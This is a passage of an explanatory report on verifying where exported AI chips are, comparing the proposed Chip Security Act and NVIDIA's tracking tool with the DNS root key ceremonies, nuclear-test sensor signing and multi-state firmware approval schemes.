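| Stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them, up to 2 years after the study | Same as March |

The June text also gives Commerce 210 days to recommend mechanisms to Congress and 270 days to publish draft rules. If the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks could start as late as December 2027, and stronger ones around the end of 2030.

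The March text would require a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden country. The duty would include signs of tampering, but companies would first get a reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism. The June text makes the reporting duty optional and lets Commerce decide who would have to report. It also ties the checks to whatever Commerce recommends to Congress, and lets Commerce waive them under certain conditions, including that they place too heavy a burden on American companies competing with foreign chipmakers.

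### The clause on kill switches

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Under the June wording, which is weaker, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area).

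The bill doesn't tell Commerce to order a kill switch, but it doesn't prohibit chipmakers from building one, and it leaves Commerce's powers under other laws unchanged. The later study of stronger mechanisms must also cover ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips. A future official who wanted chips to shut down abroad could start with that study, although the same clause would be an obstacle.

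### Who would hold the keys and see the results

The June text doesn't mention cryptographic keys. It says the bill should not be read as requiring Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. A ping would therefore probably rely on the identity the chipmaker put in the chip at the factory and on firmware the chipmaker signs.

| Power | Who would have it under the June text |
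|---|---|
| Creating the chip's identity | The chipmaker, as now |
| Signing the code that answers pings | The chipmaker, as now |
| Setting the rule | Commerce |
| Running the checks | Commerce decides who does this |
| Seeing the results | Whoever runs the checks, and Commerce if it requires reports or asks for the data |
| Stopping a chip | Nobody gains this power |

Commerce could also verify a chip's owner and location itself, keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it, and demand the information it needs from anyone involved in designing, selling or guarding the chips. It would not have to use any of these powers. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty.

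Supporters such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund see it as a strength that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are. But a company that sells or owns the chips has reasons to overlook a failed check. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party.

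### A location ping, step by step

Suppose an exporter sells a GPU to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and the nearest landmark server is in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away. A check could work like this:

1. Somebody records the chip's identity and where it should be. Commerce has to trust the exporter to name the real buyer, and the record-keeper to update the entry if the chip is sold again.
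2. The landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. Its operator has to be honest about the server's location and the time.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and replies. Commerce has to trust the chipmaker not to have kept a copy of the key or signed firmware that misuses it. It also has to trust the chip to protect the key from its owner.
4. The server stops the clock, checks the signature and calculates how far away the chip could be. Whoever supplies the list of public keys has to be honest, because a false entry could make another machine look like the chip.
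5. A reporting server compares the result with the record and passes failures to Commerce. Its operator could hide them.
6. Commerce investigates. This depends on officials who are willing to act and, for an inspection, on a foreign government that lets them in.

The calculation in step 4 is simple. If a signal travels at speed v and the reply arrives after time t, the distance d to the chip can be at most:

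d ≤ v × t / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres of Singapore. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, which is about 50% faster, a signal could not travel from Singapore to China and back in 4 milliseconds.

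An owner can delay a chip's reply to a ping but can't make it arrive faster than physics allows, so the owner can make a chip seem further away than it is but not nearer. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that this makes pings harder to fake than GPS signals, which often don't reach the inside of a data centre. A slow reply could also come from a busy network or a long cable route, so it gives investigators a reason to look further but doesn't prove smuggling.

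A smuggler with the chip in Shenzhen couldn't pass the location check by forwarding the ping from Kuala Lumpur, because the extra journey would take too long. But the smuggler could pass by copying the private key from the chip to a computer in Kuala Lumpur. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* addresses this attack by recognising a GPU from the physical quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. The method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests. If it worked at scale, the regulator would depend less on the chipmaker's keys, but somebody would have to measure every GPU before export and keep the measurements safe.

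Pings are also accurate only to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so they can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. They don't show who is using a chip either, which matters because a Chinese company can rent one over the internet.

### NVIDIA's own software

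NVIDIA already has a tool that does part of this job. The customer installs Fleet Intelligence, a free program with public source code, on its own GPU servers. The program sends data such as temperature, power use and errors to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. It determines location using data from the servers and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

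The tool also checks a GPU's identity and firmware, daily or on request. NVIDIA says the GPU signs a report using certificates that lead back to NVIDIA, and that NVIDIA's attestation service compares the report with NVIDIA's reference values. The customer sees the results on a dashboard, and NVIDIA receives them too because it runs the service. US officials can see location data in export audits, but Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA hasn't explained whether BIS will get data at other times.

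Fleet Intelligence, an optional service that NVIDIA announced in December 2025, can't disable anything. NVIDIA stressed at the time that the program could only read data and that NVIDIA's GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware noted that NVIDIA might therefore discover smuggled GPUs in China but be unable to switch them off, though the data could help show how they got there.

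On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive testified in the Senate, NVIDIA announced that its Fleet Intelligence tool would become mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs ("neoclouds"). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the tool already monitored over 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA would continue to visit customers' sites. NVIDIA did not state a start date or a penalty for refusing.

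The requirement should help with customers that want to keep buying from NVIDIA. It will do less about smugglers, who can leave the program uninstalled, although a GPU that never reports could arouse suspicion if someone expects its reports. Signed reports are available only for the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older Hopper chips, including the H100, are monitored without signed reports.

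Commerce could probably accept Fleet Intelligence as a mechanism under the bill. NVIDIA would then certify the chips' identities, sign their firmware, supply the reference values and judge the reports, so an outsider would have little chance of catching a false result.

### The dispute over whether it can work

The sponsors argue that location checks would let the United States catch smugglers and also sell more chips. The original text, published by the House Select Committee on China, suggests that better detection could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters need confidence that chips won't reach the Chinese military.

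The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that NVIDIA's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment.

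Foster supports the bill, so his account alone isn't conclusive, but NVIDIA's decision weeks later to require its own location tool makes it quite believable. The association's word "untested" is harder to dismiss, because a tool that works for cooperative customers may still fail against a smuggler who has access to a laboratory.

NVIDIA's public objection has been to kill switches and backdoors. In August 2025, it said its chips "do not and should not have" them because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The risk of hacking is a serious argument against remote shutdown, but a much weaker one against a ping that can only measure distance.

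China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for location tracking. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors.

CSET takes a position between the two sides. It compared methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were. It found that central pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust feasible system. Pings would be cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grew. CSET expects the checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but finds "significant shortcomings" that it thinks have had too little attention. It suggests letting companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to require particular ones.

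CSET judges the cost "feasible but non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that a software-only ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That estimate is a poor guide to the cost of a system that also has inspectors in many countries.

### A regulator without keys

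Because Commerce wouldn't hold any signing keys, it couldn't use the checks to shut down a company it disliked. A hacker who broke into the department's systems might steal a list of chip locations but couldn't stop the chips or change their code. The checks could also run on many chips already in use, with no new hardware.

However, Commerce could enforce the rule only through the law, because a chip would keep working no matter how many location checks it failed. A large cloud company that wants more American chips has good reason to comply, but a shell company that has already sold its chips to China has very little.

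Checking the chipmaker is harder. Commerce, or a third party it certified, could run its own landmark servers to measure the delays without relying on NVIDIA. It could also collect each chip's public key before export, which would make it difficult to add a second key for the same chip later. Neither measure requires Commerce to hold a private key. A chipmaker that had secretly kept copies of the private keys could still impersonate its chips, but the risk of losing its export business should deter an American company from cheating its own government to help a smuggler. Foreign governments would have less reason to trust the company, since the US government could order it to cheat them.

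### Whether the bill would reach DPUs

The bill probably doesn't cover a DPU sold on its own. The June text covers data centre products under certain export classifications, which are mainly for advanced AI chips and computers that contain them. It also covers "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" items. The classifications depend heavily on how much AI arithmetic a chip can do, and a DPU does little. The text excludes ordinary processors and chips whose main function is to switch network traffic, but it doesn't mention DPUs, which combine elements of both.

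A DPU inside a covered GPU server is a different case, because the rule applies to the whole server. Commerce might accept a location check that ran on the DPU, but a reply signed with the DPU's key would show only where the DPU was. A smuggler could leave the card in Kuala Lumpur and send the GPUs to Shenzhen. A safer design would have the DPU pass the ping to the GPUs, which would sign the reply.

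Even then, the bill wouldn't require anything like an approved list. A company with a limit of 500 servers could install a 501st in the same building abroad and pass every location check. The bill wouldn't require any checks for a cluster in the United States.

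## The internet's root key and nuclear-test sensors: keys held by neutral bodies

A foreign government has little reason to trust chip checks that American companies run for the American government. It might trust a neutral body that sells no chips and answers to no single state. No such body is known to hold keys to a DPU, but two organisations have long experience with similar problems. An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates internet names and addresses, holds the root key of the internet's naming system. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna certifies the keys of sensors located in the states they monitor.

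### What the root key signs

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Its top level, the root zone, lists all the top-level domains, such as .com and .uk, and the servers responsible for each. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can check signatures on the answers they receive. This check starts from a public key that the resolver already trusts, much as a network card starts from the fingerprint in its fuses.

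Different organisations hold the root zone's two signing keys (CircleID, 2023). ICANN holds the key signing key, or root key, which signs only other keys. Verisign, an American company, holds the zone signing key, which signs the root zone itself. ICANN's affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (which works under the older name IANA) checks requests to change the root zone. Verisign makes the changes, and 12 organisations run the servers that distribute the result.

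A thief with the root key could approve a false zone signing key and use it to sign a false list. The thief would still have to get that list to resolvers, for example by intercepting their traffic.

### A key ceremony

IANA uses the root key only at formal ceremonies, usually four a year, and at each one it normally approves Verisign's keys for three months. It keeps copies of the root key in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) shows staff gathering at El Segundo for the August 2026 ceremony.

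The private key is inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures without revealing the key. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), using it takes at least seven people in four roles. A ceremony goes roughly like this:

1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the safe room together.
2. Two safe controllers open the safes that contain the HSMs and the credentials that activate them.
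3. At least three of seven "crypto officers" unlock their deposit boxes inside the safe, each with a physical key that the officer keeps between ceremonies. They take out their credentials, which are in numbered bags that show if anyone has opened them.
4. The officers insert their credentials into the HSM one at a time.
5. The participants check that the keys awaiting approval really came from Verisign, and the HSM signs them.
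6. The participants switch off the HSM, seal everything in bags and return it to the safes.

The crypto officers are volunteers from the internet community who have no affiliation with IANA, ICANN or Verisign. Seven other outsiders hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and any five of them can reconstruct it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires them to prove every year that they still have their shares. If IANA loses track of a device carrying a new key between its two sites, it must treat the key as compromised and never use it.

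Cameras record access to the secure areas, and IANA reviews the logs after every ceremony. IANA publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs, according to its *DNSSEC Information*. Eight days after the ceremony of 11 February 2026, Foley (2026), who manages cryptographic keys at IANA, announced the materials from it. Outside auditors also examine the operation, and IANA (2026) reported its sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without an exception.

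### The odds of a conspiracy

IANA says it chose these combinations of people so that the chance of finding a group willing to collude is less than one in a million, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. The calculation is easy to reproduce. The chance that at least three of the seven crypto officers are dishonest is

P = Σ C(7, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(7−i), for i from 3 to 7, which is about 0.0038.

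Here C(7, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from seven. The conspirators also need the administrator (0.05), the witness (0.05) and one controller from each of two pairs (0.0975 for each pair). Multiplying all five numbers gives about 0.00000009, or one chance in 11 million.

This calculation assumes that each person decides independently. If ICANN's management or a court ordered all the staff to cooperate, only the volunteers would still be deciding independently, and the chance would rise to 0.0038, about one in 270. If a government also threatened the volunteers, the calculation would no longer mean much.

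The volunteers are also a weaker physical barrier than they seem. Their smartcards stay in IANA's building, and they take home only the keys to the boxes that hold the cards. IANA's published policy sets the PIN for every card to 11223344. Someone who controlled the building could probably drill the boxes open and use what was inside. In February 2020, a faulty lock forced IANA to have a safe drilled open, which delayed a ceremony by several days. Two months later, during the pandemic, volunteers sent their box keys to staff and watched the ceremony by video.

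IANA did both openly and for good reasons. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that, at the pandemic ceremony, IANA approved keys for nine months instead of three so that the next ceremony could wait. But a hostile government could use the same methods. The ceremony protects well against a few dishonest employees and makes secret misuse difficult. It protects much less against a state that takes over the site and doesn't mind being seen.

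### Two changes of key

Changing the root key is risky because a resolver without the new key will reject every signed answer. IANA therefore publishes the new key, signed with the old one, long before using it. Resolvers that update automatically start to trust the new key after it has appeared in their checks for 30 days. Others need a software update or an administrator to add it.

ICANN planned the first change of the root key for 2017 but postponed it for a year because data showed that many operators weren't ready. The change took place on 11 October 2018 and went well. APNIC's *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018) quotes ICANN as saying it had heard of only two internet providers with outages that might have been connected to the change.

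The second change took longer to prepare. IANA generated a new key in April 2023 but abandoned it because the HSM had reached the end of its supported life, according to ICANN slides published by NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group. IANA switched to a different make of HSM and generated another key in April 2024. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the new key appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025, 21 months before its first use. By comparison, Microsoft gave Linux distributors eight months with its new Secure Boot certificate.

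The new key took over on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone to plan and it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found only isolated failures in the first days. One administrator reported that mail servers on older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains, and an ASUS router user found that the router's firmware included only the old key. IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

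These results are encouraging for updating keys on DPUs. But an administrator whose resolver fails can turn off the signature check and fix the software later. A DPU that missed the update and had no way to turn off the check might need a technician with special authorisation.

### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister asked ICANN to revoke the domains .ru, .рф and .su. He also asked it to help revoke the certificates that secure websites under those domains, and to shut down root servers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg (Fedorov, 2022).

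ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March. In his letter, which OnlineDomain (2022) reproduced, he expressed concern for Ukrainians but described ICANN as an independent technical organisation. He wrote that it had "no sanction-levying authority" and that its mission did not include punishing anyone, as Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off* reports. He also argued that cutting off part of the internet would damage trust in the whole system and make it harder for people there to get reliable information. Part of the request was beyond ICANN's power because other organisations issue website certificates.

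The refusal is good evidence that ICANN will turn down a sympathetic request from a government that can't compel it, but weak evidence about how it would respond to an order from the US government, which has far more power over it than the Ukrainian government does.

The safes and the volunteer crypto officers played no part in ICANN's decision. Ukraine asked for .ru to be removed from the list, which is signed with Verisign's key. If ICANN had agreed, the crypto officers could not have blocked the change, because they approve only Verisign's keys. Similarly, a neutral body that guarded the firmware key for DPUs could not block changes to the approved list of servers if somebody else could still edit it.

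### The end of US oversight and the exposure that remains

The US government initially supervised the root key. The DNSSEC Deployment Initiative's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010) quotes ICANN as providing the signing service on behalf of the US Department of Commerce. Commerce also had to authorise each change to the root zone before Verisign made it.

In March 2014, Commerce announced that it would hand its role to the internet community, provided that no government or group of governments replaced it. ICANN set up the affiliate that now runs IANA, and let the organisations and users that take part in ICANN's work reject its budgets and remove its directors. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge refused to delay it. Commerce's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016, and changes to the root zone have gone ahead without government approval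 since.

But ICANN and its affiliate are still California corporations, Verisign is based in Virginia, and both key sites are in the United States. American courts can issue orders to all three organisations, and ICANN has to follow American sanctions law and get licences where it needs them.

Victims of terrorism with American court judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea have already tried to use this exposure. In 2014 they tried to seize those countries' top-level domains from ICANN. The federal appeals court in Washington refused in August 2016, mainly because of the harm to others who relied on the domains. The decision left open what would happen if Congress or the president ordered ICANN to remove a domain.

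Everyone uses the same root zone, which probably protects the root key more than the law does. The whole world would notice within hours if .ru disappeared. If IANA refused to sign at all, lookups would eventually fail for every resolver that checks signatures, including those in the United States. A DPU key is a more tempting tool because its holder could act against one company's cluster and leave every other cluster running, so its custodian should expect more pressure than IANA has faced.

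### Sensors in the host's hands

IANA protects a key in its own building, but the CTBTO has the harder task of trusting equipment that other people possess. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, because some of the states it names haven't ratified it, but the organisation already runs most of the monitoring network. The full network would have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air, or collect radioactive particles and gases. Local institutions such as universities and geological surveys often run them under contract.

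The other members worry that the host state will send false data after a secret test, while the host worries that the equipment will send out more than the treaty allows. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, studied this problem for earlier test-ban talks with the Soviet Union. Encrypting the data would have prevented forgery but stopped the host from seeing what was leaving its territory. With public-key signatures, the station can send readable data that the host can inspect in full but can't change unnoticed.

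Simmons also found a weakness in this solution. Many signature methods use a random number, and a dishonest designer could choose that number to hide a short message in the signature. A company with a DPU it didn't design would worry that the card's reports could hide messages in the same way.

### How a station signs its data

The procedure varies between types of station, but for a seismic station that sends data continuously it works roughly as follows:

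1. A signing device at the station generates a key pair. The private key stays in the device, and the operator sends the public key to Vienna.
2. The CTBTO's certification authority confirms which station the key belongs to and issues a certificate.
3. The station converts the sensor's signal into numbers and adds the time and a set of status flags. It signs each short block of data.
4. The data travel to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which checks the signature against the certificate. Member states can also obtain the data and check them.
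5. Commands to the station carry signatures too. The station checks that a command comes from an authorised sender before it starts a calibration, for example, or creates a new key pair.

The CTBTO therefore certifies a station's identity without knowing its private key. A dishonest employee in Vienna could certify a false key, but the host has its own copy of the real data and could expose the forgery. If someone steals a station's key, the CTBTO can revoke the certificate and have the station create a new key pair. A regulator could certify DPUs in the same way.

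The status flags help detect tampering because they can show that someone has opened the equipment housing or the vault door, broken a seal or moved the equipment. They also show whether the clock has lost its satellite signal, which matters because false times would move the apparent location of an explosion. Staff from Vienna visit the stations, and analysts compare each station's data with data from its neighbours.

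### False signals and missing data

A valid signature doesn't show that the sensor measured the right thing. A host could disturb the ground next to a seismometer to hide a weak signal, or feed clean air to a radioactivity station. Either station would still sign its data correctly. Similarly, if an operator ran a cable around its DPUs, the cards would sign accurate reports covering only the traffic that passed through them.

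The test-ban network has some protection against this because vibrations from an explosion can reach stations in many other countries. All of those stations would have to report the same false data. Traffic between server 500 and server 501 never leaves the building, so there may be no independent sensor to compare with. Inspectors could look for other evidence, such as the building's power use, but they might not notice a single extra server.

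A host can also stop sending data. On 8 August 2019, an explosion during a Russian missile test near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed several people and released radiation. Over the next few days, four radioactivity stations in Russia stopped transmitting. The operators of two stations told the CTBTO they had communication problems, and Russian officials said that sending data was voluntary. At least two stations were transmitting again by 20 August.

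The CTBTO knew at once that the data were missing but couldn't make the stations transmit. It is still uncertain whether Russia cut them off deliberately, though four failures in so short a time look suspicious. A DPU scheme would need rules for this situation in advance. For example, a cluster that stopped reporting for more than 24 hours could lose its licence unless it let inspectors in.

### How far the two cases apply to DPUs

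The two systems solve different parts of the custody problem, and a DPU that enforced an approved list would need both.

| Question | Root key | Test-ban stations |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the private key? | In an HSM at IANA's own sites | At the station, in the host's hands |
| What does a signature approve? | Verisign's keys for the root zone | Data from the station or commands to it |
| Who can revoke a key? | IANA | The CTBTO |
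| What makes misuse hard? | Several people in different roles, outside volunteers and published records | Seals, status flags and comparison with other stations |
| How could someone still cheat? | Take over the site, or change the list without touching the root key | Deceive the sensor, extract the key or cut the connection |
| What happens if signatures stop? | Lookups eventually fail on resolvers that check signatures | Monitoring loses data, but the host's activities continue |

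The last row matters most for a custodian. The stations only report, so a host loses nothing by keeping them running unless it has something to hide. A DPU that blocks traffic can stop a legitimate training run by mistake, which gives the owner a reason to remove it. An error by the holder of a DPU key could cost a company millions of dollars in a few days, whereas one in Vienna could cause a false alarm.

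A neutral body could start with cards that only report, as the test-ban stations do. Stealing its keys would then be much less dangerous, and more governments might accept the cards. The cards wouldn't prevent a violation, but a regulator could still respond to one.

### What a neutral custodian would need

A custodian of DPU keys would need steady funding that no single contributor could cut off in a dispute. ICANN gets most of its money from fees on domain names, so governments have little financial power over it. The CTBTO, which has a budget of roughly $130 million a year, depends on contributions from states. A small fee on each card could pay for a DPU custodian, but the custodian might then be reluctant to offend the largest cardmakers. A reserve covering several years' costs would help whether the money came from fees or from states.

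The legal seat is harder to choose. ICANN is an ordinary corporation with no immunity from US courts, so its neutrality depends on its own rules and on the restraint of the United States. The CTBTO has an agreement with Austria that protects its premises and gives it immunity from legal proceedings. A similar agreement would suit a DPU custodian, preferably in a country without a large AI or chip industry. Immunity would also stop a company from suing after a wrongful shutdown, so the custodian would need a tribunal that could hear an appeal within days. The vendor and the custodian's employees would still be exposed to threats from their own governments.

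The custodian's staff would have to understand what they were signing. This is easier for IANA, because its HSM signs a short list of keys whose origin people can check in one sitting. A firmware release can contain hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and a serious flaw may be in just one of them. The custodian would need engineers who could review each change and rebuild the release, with outside laboratories for the larger reviews. It would have to compete with AI companies for those engineers.

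It would also have to work much faster than IANA. IANA's rules require it to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. In an emergency it can publish a temporary replacement for the root key within 48 hours, but if the old key is lost, resolvers get at least another 30 days to install the new one. These delays are acceptable because Verisign already holds signatures covering at least 33 days. But an attacker could exploit a serious flaw in a DPU within hours. Keeping one signer on duty at all times takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four full-time employees. Keeping three on duty would take at least 13 employees, not counting holiday cover or the engineers who review the code.

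The custodian could be both careful and quick by using two keys, as the root zone does. It could keep a main key offline and use it four times a year, with outside witnesses, to approve a working key for the next three months. On-call staff would sign urgent fixes with the working key. The cards could refuse any release signed with the working key that added servers to the approved list, so someone who stole that key couldn't openly loosen the rule. The thief could still sign malicious code until the key expired or the custodian revoked it.

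None of this would give the custodian any authority without the vendor's consent. IANA's public key is in resolvers because software makers chose to include it, and they can replace it with an update. Only NVIDIA could make existing BlueField cards accept the custodian's key, and it could later reverse that on its own. On a Caliptra card, the custodian could take the owner's key slot if the maker and the owner both cooperated. Future cards could require the custodian's signature from the first code they run, but the vendor would have to agree before manufacture, probably because a law or a large customer required it.

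## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: rule changes signed by several states

Rival states might never agree on a neutral body to hold the keys to DPUs, but they could hold the keys jointly, so that a rule changes only when enough of them sign. Three reports from April 2025, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, develop this approach for a device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple, who came up with the idea, co-wrote the overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A second report, by Petrie and Aarne, covers the engineering. The third, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), covers the politics, including who should approve a rule change and what happens when the approvers disagree.

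### A second processor beside the AI chip

In a flexHEG, each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". In the strongest version, this processor sits on the data path to and from the AI chip, so it can read, encrypt or stop the traffic. Outsiders can then treat the AI chip as a black box, so its maker doesn't have to reveal how it works.

One possible rule limits the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Each guarantee processor keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip that has contributed to its data. It sends the log along with any data it passes on, and the receiver keeps the higher number for each chip. The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a single running total, chip A would add B's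 3,000 to its own 2,000 and show 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. A log for a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

The enclosure protects both processors. It might contain a mesh of fine wires whose electrical resistance changes if somebody cuts them. A break-in would wipe the secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip, for example by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. Petrie and Aarne think governments could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, so early versions would need inspections too.

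States would also have to trust that no one had altered the devices at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. They also suggest taking apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. At that rate, if an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If the attacker needed only three altered devices to connect two clusters secretly, that chance would fall to about 0.3%.

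### Why the network card is a good place to start

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for outsiders to modify. It already handles the data that servers exchange, and modern cards have encryption hardware. A card can also read an AI chip's memory directly and, unlike a processor inside the chip, can come from a different manufacturer. Amazon, for example, whose Nitro system is a model for the design, puts its own cards in racks of NVIDIA chips.

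Petrie and Aarne estimate that if a chipmaker instead started building guarantee processors into its AI chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Encryption also takes less computation at the network card. They estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic to the wider network would take work equal to about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, compared with 3% for its NVLink traffic and 11% for its memory traffic.

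A card on its own misses NVLink traffic. It might also get false readings of the AI chip's memory, because the readings pass through other components that a skilled attacker could alter. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, NVIDIA's confidential computing blocked these memory readings altogether.

Large cloud companies have their own cluster configuration systems and encryption hardware. Petrie and Aarne say replacing these with a flexHEG version would be possible but costly. The companies would therefore have reason to resist even if they did not object to the rule. A fault in the card could interrupt every training run, and each faster generation of network would need a new card. AWS would also have to open part of Nitro to foreign auditors or put someone else's processor inside it.

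The plug-in module that manages a server is easier to replace because it matters less for performance. But it isn't on the main data path, so an operator could more easily feed it false readings.

Existing cards would still accept firmware signed only by the vendor, so the states would need new cards whose permanent code checks for the states' signatures.

### How a rule change takes effect

Suppose five states approve the firmware for all network cards in large AI clusters, and the current firmware limits each cluster to 500 servers. A change could work like this:

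1. The states agree on new firmware, and each state signs the firmware's fingerprint with its own key.
2. The operator loads the firmware and the signatures onto its cards. This doesn't require an internet connection.
3. Each card checks the signatures against its list of approvers, counting each approver only once. It installs the firmware if at least k of the n approvers have signed.
4. A secure clock on the card starts counting down the firmware's lifetime, which might be three months.
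5. Before the time runs out, the states approve another update or extend the current one.
6. If they do neither, the card locks down or falls back to a restricted baseline mode.

In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, every approver has to sign a rule change, but a majority can extend the existing rules past their expiry date. The approvers would be a few major states or blocs, and smaller states could share one key. The expiry date stops owners from keeping old firmware indefinitely. The first firmware versions might expire after only a month, so that fixes for early bugs would reach every device quickly.

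The number of signatures required can also depend on the type of change. Petrie and Aarne suggest a large majority for complete updates and a smaller one for adjusting a value within a fixed range. Three of the five states could then move the limit anywhere between 400 and 600 servers, while new code would still need all five.

The baseline mode would allow work too small to be dangerous, along with specific tasks the authorities had permanently approved, such as running a particular AI model. On a network card, it might let groups of 16 servers exchange data freely and block everything else. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, because the approvers couldn't take it away. But the approvers also couldn't force owners to install a fix for it, so any loophole would be permanent. Aarne and Petrie think early flexHEGs may have to do without a baseline mode.

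### The odds with five signers

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of controlling each of the five signers, through bribery, threats or theft, and that each signer's fate is independent of the others'. As with the root key's crypto officers, the chance of controlling at least m of them is

P(m) = Σ C(5, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(5−i), for i from m to 5.

A bad update needs k signatures, so it passes with probability P(k).

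The same formula works for refusals, for example if each signer has a 10% chance of refusing to sign an update that the devices need. Blocking the update takes n − k + 1 refusals, as with jointly issued licences. Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few. If an update needs four of five signatures, one refusal doesn't block it, because the other four signers can still approve it.

| Signatures required | Chance that a bad update passes | Refusals needed to block | Chance that a needed update is blocked |
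|---|---|---|---|
| The only signer | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 3 | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 41% |

Requiring signatures from three of five states makes the system less likely than a single signer to approve a bad update or fail to approve a good one. Requiring all five makes a bad update extremely unlikely, but the states would fail to approve one or two of the four quarterly updates each year. Some of those updates would contain security fixes, and delaying them would help attackers.

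The majority extension keeps the cards running when this happens. It fails only if three states refuse, which has a 0.86% chance each quarter. Over five years, or 20 quarters, the chance of at least one failure is about 16%, which is high for an event that could stop every large cluster at once.

If a single signature could extend the current rules, an accidental shutdown would be almost impossible, because all five states would have to refuse. But there would be a 41% chance that an attacker could keep an outdated rule in force by controlling at least one of the five.

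### Allies count as fewer signers

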